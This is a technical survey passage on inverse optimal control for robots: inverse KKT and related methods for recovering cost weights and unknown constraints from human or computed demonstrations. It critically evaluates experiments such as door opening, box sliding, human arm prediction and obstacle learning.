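The conditions require ψ to be at least zero for every state and action, and exactly zero for those the demonstrator uses. The first requirement makes V(x) a lower bound on the future cost from x. The second means that the demonstrator's behaviour achieves this bound, so no other behaviour can have a lower cost.

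Unlike ordinary inverse KKT, these conditions compare the road the driver took (50 minutes and 35 kilometres) with the alternative (40 minutes and 50 kilometres). If V is zero at the destination, the equality for the chosen road sets V at the start to 50w₁ + 35w₂. The inequality for the other road then requires 40w₁ + 50w₂ to be at least as large. This comparison misleads the observer if the driver chose out of habit.

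In the inverse problem, V and the weights are unknown, and ψ is linear in both. The method minimises the average of ψ over the demonstrator's visits, while requiring ψ to be non-negative everywhere. It also requires the integral of ψ over all states and actions to be at least one, which excludes the zero solution. The method approximates the functions by polynomials to make the problem finite. It then needs only moments of the data, such as the average of x² or of x times a.

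An observer who knows the noise distribution can correct these averages, as with σ² in the example of the hand, and can do the same for higher powers. The researchers also use the dynamics to obtain further equations for the moments. Estimating the moments and solving for the weights are both convex problems, so neither step can get stuck in a local minimum.

They prove that the average of ψ under the estimated cost approaches zero as first the number of recordings and then the degrees of the polynomials increase. In the limit, the demonstrator's behaviour is therefore globally optimal under the estimated cost. The theorem does not guarantee that the weights approach the true ones, because several costs may explain the same behaviour.

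The observer must know the dynamics and the features as well as the noise distribution. States and actions must stay within bounded sets, and the same actions must be available in every state. The recordings must also cover all the states that matter for the demonstrator's long-run behaviour.

Wang, Ringh and Zhang tested the method on a linear system with two state components and one input, using 100 randomly chosen costs. For each cost, they generated 256 recordings of ten steps and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to states and actions that could range from −1 to 1. After they scaled the three weights to a vector of length one, the errors in the two state weights averaged less than 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.012. These results are good, but V is essentially quadratic here, so polynomials of degree two are enough and the experiment tests the noise correction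 more than the polynomial approximation. The method will be hard to apply to a seven-joint arm, which has 21 state and input components, because polynomials of degree four in 21 variables have 12,650 coefficients.

### Choosing between the methods

The times in the table come from different computers and problems, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. All the methods assume that the observer knows the features and dynamics.

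| Method | Main further assumptions | Computation | Guarantee with noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel | The planner finds the optimum that the demonstrator used | One planned motion per candidate; 8 s for a two-joint arm | Consistent for suitable convex forward problems if the search finds the global minimum |
| Single-level | No inequality constraints in the tested version | 0.5 s for the same arm | None proved for the tested version |
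| Maximum likelihood | Gaussian noise of known size | 1 to 3 s for ten steps; can grow exponentially with the constraints | Expected likelihood is highest at the true weights for unconstrained linear systems with quadratic costs |
| Errors in variables | All recordings repeat one motion | 50 to 110 s for 10 to 20 steps | Consistent for linear systems with quadratic features and linear constraints if the solver finds the global minimum |
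| Projection along the manifold | Smooth functions; each optimal trajectory determines its weights | About a quarter of the bilevel time | None proved |
| Occupation measures | Globally optimal behaviour without a time limit; known noise distribution | Convex, but grows rapidly with the number of variables | The estimated cost explains the behaviour in the limit |

For human movements that stay away from joint limits, the single-level method is a good first choice because it is fast and its lack of inequality constraints matters little. If limits or contacts shape the motion, a bilevel method is slower, but its planner handles those constraints. Inverse KKT can still provide starting weights for either method.

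All these methods except the one based on occupation measures treat the gap between the recording and the nearest optimal trajectory as noise, but the gap may instead come from a wrong model. Mehrdad and colleagues re-examined recordings of 15 people pointing at a bar, each from five starting postures. An earlier study had used a bilevel method to find constant weights for these movements. Those weights gave an average joint-angle error of 15.4°, far more than motion capture would cause. When the weights could change during the movement, the error fell to 9.6°, although a model with so many more weights would fit better anyway.

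Using a single set of changing weights for all people and postures is a harder test. The paper reports an error of 11.2° for this test, a reduction of about 27%, but its figures for the individual postures average 12.5°, a reduction of about a fifth.

Becanovic, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, show how to detect a wrong list of features when the forward problem is convex and quadratic. They compute upper and lower bounds on the distance from the data to the nearest trajectory that is globally optimal for some choice of weights. If the lower bound is larger than the sensor's error, no weights can explain the recording, and the observer has to change the features or the constraints.

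## What has the method achieved in robot manipulation?

Englert and colleagues developed inverse KKT for tasks in which a robot has to move an object, which requires touching the object and not just coming close. Suppose a hand moves along a line, with its resting place at 0 and a door handle half a metre away. If contact with the handle is a cost feature, the hand minimises w₁x² + w₂(x − 0.5)². With weights that sum to one, it stops 0.5w₁ metres short of the handle, so the gap is less than a millimetre only if w₁ is below 0.002. If contact is instead the equality constraint x − 0.5 = 0, the gap is zero whatever the weights are.

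Whether contact is modeled as a cost feature or a constraint also affects the inverse problem. A contact feature has zero gradient at the handle, so inverse KKT puts all the weight on it. If contact is a constraint instead, the estimate depends only on the directions in which the arm can still move.

Rickenbach and colleagues showed that noise makes active inequality constraints look inactive, so they are left out of the estimate. Contacts avoid this problem because they are modelled as equality constraints, to which complementary slackness doesn't apply. A recording that misses the handle by a millimetre therefore still counts as contact, but someone has to specify when the contact begins and ends.

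When the robot plans its own motion, Englert and colleagues' planner returns the multipliers along with the trajectory. The multipliers indicate when each constraint is active, which a controller can use to make the contact more robust.

### Choosing the features and constraints

To choose the features and constraints, Englert and colleagues begin with a broad list of quantities that might matter for the task. In their robot experiments, these are measures of smoothness, such as squared accelerations or torques, and the positions and orientations of robot parts and objects relative to one another. They evaluate many of these quantities only at key moments in the demonstration, such as when the hand stops moving or releases an object.

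The researchers then compare the demonstrations. A quantity with the same value in all of them becomes an equality constraint, and the others remain in the cost. For example, if a teacher opens a door from two starting positions, the gripper takes different paths to the handle but has the same position relative to it during the grasp, so that relative position becomes a constraint. The researchers use their own knowledge of the task to choose inequality constraints, which prevent collisions, keep the joints within their limits and restrict the direction in which an object can move.

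The rule turns whatever stayed the same across the demonstrations into a constraint, even if the task didn't require it. If the teacher happens to keep the gripper level in both demonstrations, the robot must always keep it level, even where that makes the handle unreachable. The opposite error occurs if the teacher grips the handle at a different point each time, because the relative position then varies and the rule leaves it in the cost, which no longer guarantees contact. Varied demonstrations make the first error less likely and the second more likely. The rule also requires exact equality, which recorded values never satisfy, so in practice it needs a tolerance, which Englert and colleagues don't specify.

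### A point that has to touch a line

In the simplest contact test by Englert and colleagues, a point moves in a plane for six time steps. It must travel from a start to a goal, touch a line at the third and fourth steps, and move down by one unit during the contact. The researchers computed 12 reference motions with different starts, goals and lines, used four to learn the cost function, and tested it on the other eight.

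The experiment compared three methods. The first, inverse KKT with hand-designed features, used smoothness measures and linear features around four points in the plane, with the contact as a constraint. The second, Levine and Koltun's likelihood, used the same features, but it cannot handle constraints, so the contact became part of the cost. The third, the kernel version of inverse KKT, needs no hand-designed features. In the table, the error is the sum of the absolute differences from the reference motions, and the violation is the distance from the line during contact.

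| Method | Error, training | Error, test | Violation, training | Violation, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse KKT with features | 0.027 | 0.469 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Inverse KKT with kernel | 0.946 | 66.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Levine and Koltun | 0.015 | 0.646 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 |

The researchers describe the two methods that use features as performing similarly. Levine and Koltun's method fitted the training motions better, while inverse KKT did better on the test motions. With only eight test motions and no measure of spread, the difference between 0.469 and 0.646 is weak evidence that either method is better.

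The difference in constraint violation is clearer, but it comes from the planner, not the learned weights. Both versions of inverse KKT use a planner that enforces contact, so the violation is no larger than rounding error. Even the kernel version, whose motions are otherwise far from the reference, touches the line precisely, so this precision is no evidence that the weights are right.

The kernel version builds a separate cost for each time step. This cost is a sum of bell-shaped functions, one for each demonstration:

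cₜ(xₜ) = Σ_d αₜ⁽ᵈ⁾ k(x̂ₜ⁽ᵈ⁾, xₜ).

The function k equals one when the two positions coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. In this test, it also compares the start, goal and line of the two scenarios. The unknowns are the heights α, which may be positive or negative but must sum to one.

Englert and colleagues attribute the poor test result to the simple bell shape and suggest learning a combination of several kernels. In a scenario unlike the four training ones, every bell is close to zero, so the cost is almost flat and gives the planner little guidance. The formula has two other weaknesses that they do not discuss. First, each cost depends on the position at a single time step, so it cannot favor smooth motion. Second, the heights must sum to one, so at least one of them is positive. A positive bell peaks at a demonstrated position, where its slope is zero, so the demonstration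 can satisfy the stationarity condition there even though its cost is a maximum. The sign condition w ≥ 0 doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the version with squared features.

### Sliding a box

The next task was to slide a box across a table to a given position and orientation. The simulated robot had a hand with two fingers and 10 degrees of freedom, and the box added three more. Equality constraints kept the fingers on the box during the slide. An inequality constraint allowed the box to move only in the direction the fingers pushed, so the robot could not pull it backwards.

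From three synthetic demonstrations, inverse KKT estimated 537 parameters. The features it selected were joint acceleration, the box's position and orientation relative to the target, the fingertips' position relative to the box, and the hand's position and orientation relative to the box. With the learned cost, the planner produced motions for a wide range of starting and target positions. The researchers wanted geometrically realistic motion and did not simulate the physics of sliding, so the test doesn't show whether a real box would slip or turn under the fingers.

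The researchers also compared the method with a bilevel search. Its outer loop used covariance matrix adaptation, which samples many candidate weights, keeps the better ones and samples again around them. The search minimised the squared distance between the planned motions and the demonstrations.

| Method | Squared error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse KKT | 0.00021 | 49 s |
| Bilevel search | 0.00542 | 7,117 s |

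Inverse KKT was 144 times as fast as the bilevel search, and its error was about 26 times smaller. The smaller error is surprising, because the bilevel search minimises this error directly and inverse KKT does not. But the bilevel search stopped far from the best solution after about 4,900 iterations, since the weights found by inverse KKT would have scored better on its objective than the weights it returned. The result therefore shows how hard it is to search 537 dimensions without derivatives, and is not evidence that comparing motions is a worse criterion than the KKT residual. The researchers add that this kind of search has no natural way to keep weights positive and is hard to initialise.

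The gap would probably be smaller for a problem with fewer weights or a search that uses derivatives. For comparison, Englert and colleagues cite a study of pointing movements in which a similar black-box method needed 2,000 to 4,000 forward solutions. The synthetic demonstrations also favour inverse KKT because they have no recording errors.

### Opening a door and closing drawers

Englert and colleagues then used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. To teach it to open a door, a person guided its left arm by hand in two demonstrations, a technique called kinesthetic teaching. The demonstrations started from different positions, and each included turning the handle to unlock the door. The robot tracked the door's angle using a visual marker on the door. The trajectory combined this angle with the arm's seven joint angles, so the cost function could depend directly on how far the door was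 open.

In a door-opening task, inverse KKT selected cost function terms for the gripper's position and orientation relative to the handle before and after unlocking, the gripper's orientation throughout the opening motion, and the door's final position. Constraints kept the gripper on the door and the rest of the robot's body away from it. The robot could then open the door from other starting positions and to other angles.

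For the second task, the robot had to close the drawers of a shelf with its right arm. The researchers demonstrated the motion once on each of two drawers and provided nine features and two constraints. The learned cost function worked for all four drawers, including the two without demonstrations.

Englert and colleagues solved the forward problem again with the recovered weights for every new motion, and a real robot carried out the resulting motions. This makes the tests demanding in one respect, because Bečanović and colleagues complain that researchers rarely take this step. Two demonstrations are also very few.

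The researchers document the results with pictures and videos but report no success rates for either task. They don't give the number of attempts or measure how far the door's final angle was from its target, and they don't compare inverse KKT with any other method on the real robot. It is unclear how much the learned weights contributed, because the constraints already kept the gripper on the handle and the robot's body away from the door. Running the same planner with equal weights on all features would have shown whether the learned weights mattered.

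### Why did the hand-guided demonstrations work?

The robot experiments are hard to reconcile with the paper's noise test, in which a simulated arm missed its target once the noise exceeded a standard deviation of 2 × 10⁻⁵. A person pushing a robot's arm through a door-opening motion cannot be nearly that precise.

One explanation is that people make a different kind of error. If the noise in the test was independent at each time step, it produced rapid jitter, and the gradient of squared acceleration is extremely sensitive to jitter. A person guiding a heavy arm deviates slowly. Away from the ends of the motion, a deviation of 0.01 radians that rises and falls once over 50 time steps adds only about a hundredth as much to that gradient as independent errors of 0.00002 radians, even though it is 500 times as large. The arm's own joint sensors would also avoid most of the jitter that a camera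 adds. Smoothing the recordings would help further, but the researchers mention no such step.

Another explanation is that the weights were wrong but the constraints made up for it. In the door task, the planner puts the gripper on the handle whatever the weights are, whereas in the noise test the arm reached the target only if the target's weight was large enough. The kernel version's perfect contact shows that constraints can make up for wrong weights, but not that they did so on the PR2.

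Imperfect motions may also have been enough to complete the tasks. An arm can open a door even if it takes an awkward route, and without a count of failures, nobody can tell how often the motion went wrong.

The published evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and all of them may be partly true. Knowing the residual of the hand-guided demonstrations would help distinguish them, as would repeating the noise test with slow deviations. The experiments so far support the claim that a robot can obtain a usable motion from imperfect demonstrations, but not that the recovered weights describe what the teacher wanted.

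### Learning from a single demonstration

In *Learning Manipulation Skills from a Single Demonstration* (Englert and Toussaint, 2018), a person guides the robot's arm once, and the robot then improves the motion by trial and error. Inverse KKT estimates the cost from the improved motion, rather than directly from the demonstration as in earlier work.

A trajectory for opening a cabinet has 200 time steps and 11 degrees of freedom, or 2,200 numbers, which is too many to learn by trial and error. The researchers assume that success depends on only a few parameters of the contact. For the cabinet, these are the final angle of the door, the final angle of its knob, and the opening of the gripper, which determines how hard it squeezes. The robot repeats three steps:

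1. It chooses new contact parameters, based on statistical models of which parameters succeed and how much force they require.
2. A planner computes the smoothest complete trajectory that has these contact parameters.
3. The robot carries out the trajectory and records the force and whether the cabinet opened.

The first step balances improvement against safety. Among parameters that the model predicts will succeed, the robot gives priority to those likely to need less force. It also tries parameters near the boundary between success and failure but avoids those far beyond it, which could damage the robot or the cabinet.

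When the parameters stop changing, the researchers select the best successful trajectories and apply inverse KKT to them. This largely avoids the noise problem, because the trajectories come from the planner instead of a person's hand. They are almost exact solutions of an optimisation problem, as inverse KKT requires. But the researchers chose the planner's cost, the sum of squared accelerations, so we can't learn anything about the person who gave the demonstration from a weight on acceleration. The estimate does add a cost that relates the gripper to the object, which lets the planner apply the skill in new situations.

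The researchers tested the trial-and-error phase on three tasks with the PR2. On the cabinet task, one version of the algorithm found its best solution after 20 trials, and a more cautious version took longer but succeeded in 80% of its trials. On the door task, the contact parameters were the finger position on the handle and the opening of the fingers. The algorithm finished after 40 trials, 26 of them successful. Its failure rate averaged 35% over four runs, compared with 40% when covariance matrix adaptation chose the contact parameters. A method that adjusted 96 parameters of the motion directly made no noticeable progress in 150 trials.

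The third task was to slide open one joint of a lockbox, a puzzle whose joints block each other. The robot learned where to touch the joint and how fast to slide it. After each attempt, it tried to move the next joint to check whether the first was open, and then closed both again. It ran 59 trials without human help, and 48 succeeded. The whole process took 61 minutes.

These numbers count trials during the search, when the robot deliberately tried parameters close to failure. They don't measure how well the learned cost works, and the finished skill may be more reliable than they suggest. For the cabinet, the researchers fitted a cost to three successful trajectories and showed that it works for other initial positions and door angles, but they again give no success rate. For the door, they refer to motions from their earlier experiment with several demonstrations. For the lockbox, they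 report only the trial-and-error phase.

### Predicting how people move an object

Menner and colleagues applied the KKT conditions to people's movements as they moved an object together with a robot. A robot that can predict its partner's movements could adapt to them. The object was a chain of three light wooden links with a cardboard handle. A Kuka robot arm held one end and a person the other. In each trial, the robot moved its end and stopped, then the person had to bring two of the object's joints back to given angles. Three people did this 15 times each while cameras tracked markers on their arms and on the object.

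The researchers modelled the arm with three shoulder angles and one elbow angle, and used the velocities of these joints as inputs. The cost penalised the velocities of the arm's joints and the distance of the object's two joints from their target angles. To fix the scale of the weights, they required the four main velocity weights to sum to one. They also inferred limits on the arm's movement from the data, and almost all the limits that mattered were on the shoulder.

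The method can work with part of a motion, so they used only the first 1.2 seconds of each movement, about 60% of its length. They predicted each trial using a model estimated from the same person's other 14 trials. They also predicted each person's movements using the other two people's models. The table gives the average joint-angle errors.

| Movements of | Own model, no limits | Own model with limits | Other people's models |
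|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.96° | 0.78° | 2.39° and 3.23° |
| Person 2 | 3.26° | 2.45° | 3.59° and 3.99° |
| Person 3 | 1.87° | 1.56° | 1.91° and 2.22° |

Including limits reduced the error by 17% to 25%. Each person's own model also gave the best predictions, which suggests that the models capture individual habits. The evidence is strong for the first person but weaker for the third, for whom the second person's model was almost as good. The difference of 0.35° is smaller than the variation between trials.

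The recovered weights differ far more than the errors do. The weights on reaching the target angles were of the order of 10⁻² for the first person, 10⁻³ for the second and 10⁻⁶ for the third. Taken literally, these weights mean the third person cared about the target ten thousand times less than the first, although both followed the same instructions.

A less strange explanation may be that the prediction problem, as Menner and colleagues state it, fixes the posture at 1.2 seconds as well as the initial posture, so the model is given the posture that the movement leads to. In a rough calculation for a single joint with a velocity weight of 0.25, a target weight of 10⁻⁶ would noticeably affect only movements lasting hundreds of seconds. The third person's model therefore describes little more than an arm moving from one known posture to another at low joint speeds and within certain limits.

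Low errors are easier to achieve when the final posture is known. A simple interpolation between the two postures would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers compare their models only with each other. The study provides good evidence that including limits improves predictions, but much weaker evidence about what each person was minimising. The robot did not use the predictions to change its behaviour.

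### From recorded joints to video

Englert and colleagues wanted to extend their method to demonstrations not recorded on the robot's body. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with video from cameras that measure depth as well as colour. In one demonstration, a person turns a hammer and inserts it into place.

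Software finds the objects in the first image, selects a few characteristic points on each and tracks them through the video. Depth measurements give the positions of these points in space. These positions and the centres of the objects replace the joint angles as the state of the system, so the state can describe a deformable object, which has no joint angles.

Englert and colleagues' method needs a geometric model of the door or box. Qiu and colleagues instead train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict how the points move in response to the control inputs, which they record along with the video. They use the network's predictions as the equality constraints for the dynamics. The cost is a weighted sum of the squared distances the points travel between time steps, so it favours short motions. Qiu and colleagues choose the weights, the multipliers and the parameters of unknown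 constraints together to minimise the sum of the absolute values of the stationarity residual.

Here, no constraint holds a hand to a handle. If touching an object moves it, the network has to learn this from the demonstrations. The researchers infer constraints that require a minimum distance between a point and an object or a minimum alignment with a given direction. These constraints can change between stages of a task, and the method found three stages for the hammer.

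When the dynamics are learned, an error in them can change the estimated weights without leaving any residual, as in the example of the observer who misjudged how far each input moves a point. A geometric model largely avoids this risk. Qiu and colleagues allow the recorded motion to deviate slightly from the network's predictions, so that small prediction errors don't make the problem unsolvable. This does not correct errors in the network's derivatives, which enter the stationarity condition directly.

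The researchers tested the method in simulation and on real hardware, on tasks ranging from navigation to handling rigid and deformable objects. It was safer and succeeded more often than the methods they compared it with. The PR2 experiments lacked this kind of comparison. But the comparison tests the learned constraints and dynamics along with the cost. The researchers say the cost need not fully explain what the demonstrator wanted, and they use it mainly to work out which constraints shaped the motion.

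Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) write in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that KKT-based methods are hard to use on complex systems because they usually require known, smooth dynamics. The three researchers use learned dynamics instead, though so far only in simulation.

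## What if the constraints are unknown as well as the cost?

A person guides a robot's hand across a table and lifts it over a spot where the robot's cameras detect nothing. The person may dislike moving low over that spot, or may know that the hand must not enter it. The robot can copy the detour either way, but the two explanations lead to different behaviour in new situations. If the robot mistakes a prohibition for a dislike, it will cross the spot once the detour becomes long enough, because other costs can outweigh a dislike. The opposite mistake will make it take long detours around something harmless.

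### How a wall differs from a dislike

Suppose the hand moves in a vertical plane from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in four steps, each one unit to the right, and the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The gradient of this cost at an intermediate position xₜ is 2(2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₊₁), which is zero if the position lies midway between its neighbours. Two different detours reach a height of 2:

| Heights along the path | Vertical cost gradient at the three intermediate positions |
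|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

On the first path, the hand moves in straight lines except at the top, where something has to push it up with a force of 4. An obstacle that reaches up to height 2 can do this. Its multiplier is 4 where the hand touches it and, by complementary slackness, zero elsewhere. A cost that falls steadily with height can't explain this path, because it would push equally hard at every step. But it explains the second path exactly if each unit of height lowers the cost by 2.

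This reasoning works only if the observer limits the forms that costs and constraints can take. Otherwise, a low, wide box with a taller, narrow one in its middle also explains the second path, and enough boxes can explain any bend in any path. A preference for height that applies only at the middle step also explains the first path. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) notes more generally that when several agents each minimise their own cost under shared linear constraints, their behaviour is also an equilibrium of an unconstrained game in which each cost has an additional linear term made of the multipliers and constraint gradients.

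New start and goal positions can help distinguish an obstacle from a preference for height. If the hand starts and ends at height 3, an obstacle of height 2 would leave the path straight, while a preference for height would still lift the middle of the path by 2 units. But no demonstration can distinguish an obstacle from a dislike that begins at the same boundary and is always strong enough to keep the demonstrator out.

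### Finding the points of contact

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) turns the idea into a test for each time step, assuming the cost is known. The test sets the multipliers of the unknown constraint to zero and uses a linear program to check whether the known constraints, such as the dynamics, can cancel the cost gradient alone. If they can't, the trajectory must touch the boundary of the unknown constraint at that step. The force needed to cancel the rest of the cost gradient is perpendicular to that boundary, so it gives the direction of the constraint's gradient but not its size, because a larger multiplier could produce the same force from a smaller gradient.

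The test misses some contacts. If a hand moves straight along a flat wall without pressing against it, the residual is zero with or without the wall. The direction can also be ambiguous. In one example, a car brakes or turns just before and after it touches the boundary, so several directions fit. The researchers discard such points.

Menner and colleagues used a simpler approach to estimate the limits on people's arm movements and the cost weights together. They computed the convex hull of the recorded states and inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them, and treated each of its faces as a possible constraint. They kept a face if its multipliers added up to more than a chosen threshold.

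In a pendulum simulation, the method correctly identified the torque limit in pieces of the motion that reached it. In later pieces, the largest recorded torque got a multiplier of zero, so the method did not treat it as a limit. The motor never reached its limit in the opposite direction, so the data contained no evidence about that limit. The method represents the allowed region as convex, which means the region has no holes, so it can't represent an obstacle that people go around.

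### Searching for boxes and weights together

Chou, Ozay and Berenson handle such obstacles in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020). In the main version of their method, the forbidden region is a union of boxes, and the calculation has five steps:

1. The unknown vector θ lists the positions of the boxes' sides. The demonstrations share θ as well as the cost weights w, but not their multipliers.
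2. Every demonstration must satisfy the KKT conditions. Changing θ shifts a side without tilting it, so the gradient of each side is a known constant and the force it exerts is linear in λ.
3. Complementary slackness is no longer linear, because the distance s from a recorded point to a side now depends on θ. The researchers replace λs = 0 with λ ≤ Mz₁, s ≤ Mz₂ and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, where z₁ and z₂ can only be 0 or 1 and M is a large constant. At least one of the two binary variables is zero, which forces λ or s to be zero.
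4. A point is outside a box if it lies beyond at least one side. Further binary variables select a side for each point, and only selected sides can push.
5. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which standard solvers exist. If it has no solution, the researchers add another box and try again.

Many different boxes usually fit the same demonstrations. To test a position, the researchers require it to be allowed and solve the program again. If there is no solution, every box arrangement that fits the demonstrations forbids the position. Similarly, the position is safe if there is no solution when they require it to be forbidden. If there is a solution in both tests, the position's status remains unknown. These guarantees hold for every permitted choice of cost weights, as long as the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions exactly and the true region has the assumed form.

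In the hand example, a ledge of zero thickness at height 2 would explain the first path, so that path does not prove that any volume is forbidden. Suppose a second demonstration passes underneath and bends at (2, −1). If there is only one box, it must fill the gap between the two bends, so the positions between them are forbidden.

The range of permitted weights also matters. If sideways and vertical movement have separate weights and the vertical one can be zero, the detour adds no cost, so it can be optimal even without an obstacle. A positive lower limit on the weights rules this out.

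For a curved region such as an ellipse, θ can also change the direction of the boundary, so the force on the hand contains a product of two continuous unknowns. The researchers replace this product with a new unknown. This prevents them from recovering θ or the weights, but their answers about individual positions remain valid because the replacement only adds possible explanations.

### Tests on an arm and a quadrotor

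In the first large test, a seven-joint Kuka arm serves drinks at a bar. It must keep the glass upright, avoid the furniture and stay out of a zone around the customer. People gave five demonstrations in virtual reality, but these were only approximately optimal. The researchers therefore minimised the absolute violations of stationarity and complementary slackness, and the guarantees no longer apply.

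The program found 15 constraint parameters in 17.2 seconds, and the regions it marked as safe and forbidden matched the true ones. The researchers' earlier method, which samples lower-cost trajectories and assumes they are forbidden, did not identify the bar top and the cabinet as forbidden.

The second large test used six computed demonstrations of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flying between two buildings. There were 23 unknown constraint parameters, including limits on tilt and rotation speed. All six cost weights were 1, but the program was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each. The program took 19.4 seconds and detected that one box was not enough to describe the buildings. It learned the forbidden regions better than the earlier method did, even though the earlier method was given the exact cost function.

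Chou, Ozay and Berenson evaluate the recovered constraints in these tests but not the recovered weights. Only the quadrotor test had uncertain weights, and it used computed demonstrations. The results therefore show that one can learn constraints without knowing the cost exactly, but they are weaker evidence that one can recover both.

### Minimising the residual without binary variables

Binary variables can make the search slow, because their number grows with the number of recorded points and boxes. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, avoid them for systems with linear dynamics, a known quadratic cost and flat constraint boundaries. They minimise the squared violations of stationarity and complementary slackness, plus a small penalty on large coefficients. With either the boundary or the multipliers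 fixed, finding the other is a least-squares problem, so their algorithm alternates between the two. It adds one boundary at a time until the residual hardly falls. The alternation can stop at a suboptimal solution, so they suggest running it from several starting points.

Papadimitriou and Li compared their algorithm with the method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson on a two-dimensional task with two flat boundaries. With ten demonstrations, their algorithm identified most of the safe region, while the older method found only rectangles around the recorded paths. Both wrongly marked a similar share of the forbidden region as safe. But the older method is designed to mark only what can be proved, and Papadimitriou and Li gave it just ten query points, so it was bound to cover less.

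In another test, a simulated Fetch robot arm had to follow a reference path with its gripper. The path crossed two invisible walls, so the gripper pressed against both. The researchers first used optimal trajectories for a simplified model in which the gripper moves exactly as commanded, then the trajectories the arm actually followed in a physics simulator, which were close to the planned ones but no longer optimal. They report that one demonstration was enough to locate the walls well and that the method still worked with the suboptimal trajectories, although the residual was larger. The starting positions were always close together and the reference path guaranteed contact, so the test doesn't show what happens when demonstrations rarely touch a wall.

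### Choosing the next demonstration

An observer learns little about a constraint from demonstrations that never touch it, so it helps to choose the demonstrations deliberately. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the observer choose where the next demonstrations start and end.

They describe the unknown constraint function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every position. Chou, Wang and Berenson had introduced this model for constraints, fitting it to the points of contact and the boundary directions there. The model is more flexible than a few boxes. For a tree-shaped obstacle, it wrongly marked 0.6% of positions as safe, compared with 14.9% for a two-hour search with six boxes. When the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the search used this information, the search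 made no errors, while the Gaussian process wrongly marked 3.2% as safe.

To choose new demonstrations, Qiu and colleagues draw several plausible constraint functions from the model. On the boundary of each, they find the position where the model is most uncertain. They choose start and goal positions for which the shortest path should touch the obstacle there. Because they don't know whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards at that position, they choose one start and goal pair for each case. The demonstrator solves the new tasks, and the researchers update the model.

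The table gives the percentage of positions that each approach misclassified as safe or forbidden. The double integrator is a point whose acceleration the demonstrator controls.

| System | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 0.81% | 5.77% |
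| Double integrator in three dimensions | 0.86% | 2.76% |

The gain was smaller in some other tests. For one obstacle in two dimensions, the error was 2.38% with chosen demonstrations and 3.08% with random ones. The researchers also tested a seven-joint arm in simulation and on real hardware. They report fewer errors with chosen demonstrations than with random ones but give no percentages, because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample well.

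The method assumes that the demonstrator minimises a known cost, the sum of squared step lengths. It therefore chooses demonstrations that show where a boundary is, not whether the demonstrator avoids a region because it is prohibited or because they dislike it.

### What the observer must know in advance

All these methods replace some missing knowledge with assumptions:

| Method | Cost | Constraint | Dynamics |
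|---|---|---|---|
| Menner and colleagues | Features known, weights unknown | Convex region | Known |
| Chou, Ozay and Berenson | Features known, weights within a range | Boxes or another known form | Known |
| Papadimitriou and Li | Known | Flat boundaries | Known and linear |
| Qiu and colleagues | Known | Smooth function | Known |

Zhang and colleagues learn the dynamics but still assume that the cost is known. When they also knew the constraint's form and had to find only one number, a single demonstration could be enough. For a simulated running robot that must not go past position −3, they estimated the limit as −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit and larger KKT residuals in its demonstrations, they estimated −2.05.

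The KKT conditions alone helped little when a neural network had to learn a constraint of unknown form. Over five simulated tasks, the network gave a forbidden state a higher danger score than a safe one in 56% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well on only one task, where it reached 98%. This is not a fair test of the full KKT conditions, because the researchers had to ignore most of the links between time steps to keep training stable. But the result is consistent with the other methods, since the conditions apply only at recorded points and the observer needs further assumptions to infer what is allowed between them.

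Zhang and colleagues fill this gap with imagined trajectories that would have cost less than the demonstration. If the demonstrator is globally optimal, such a trajectory must break a constraint. Adding these trajectories raised the average from 56% to 75%. They also replaced the known cost with a learned one, which worked better when it matched the true cost's gradients as well as its values. But they trained it on the true cost, so the true cost was still known. If the observer doesn't know the cost, the argument fails, because a trajectory that seems to have a lower cost may break no constraint and just contain something the demonstrator dislikes.
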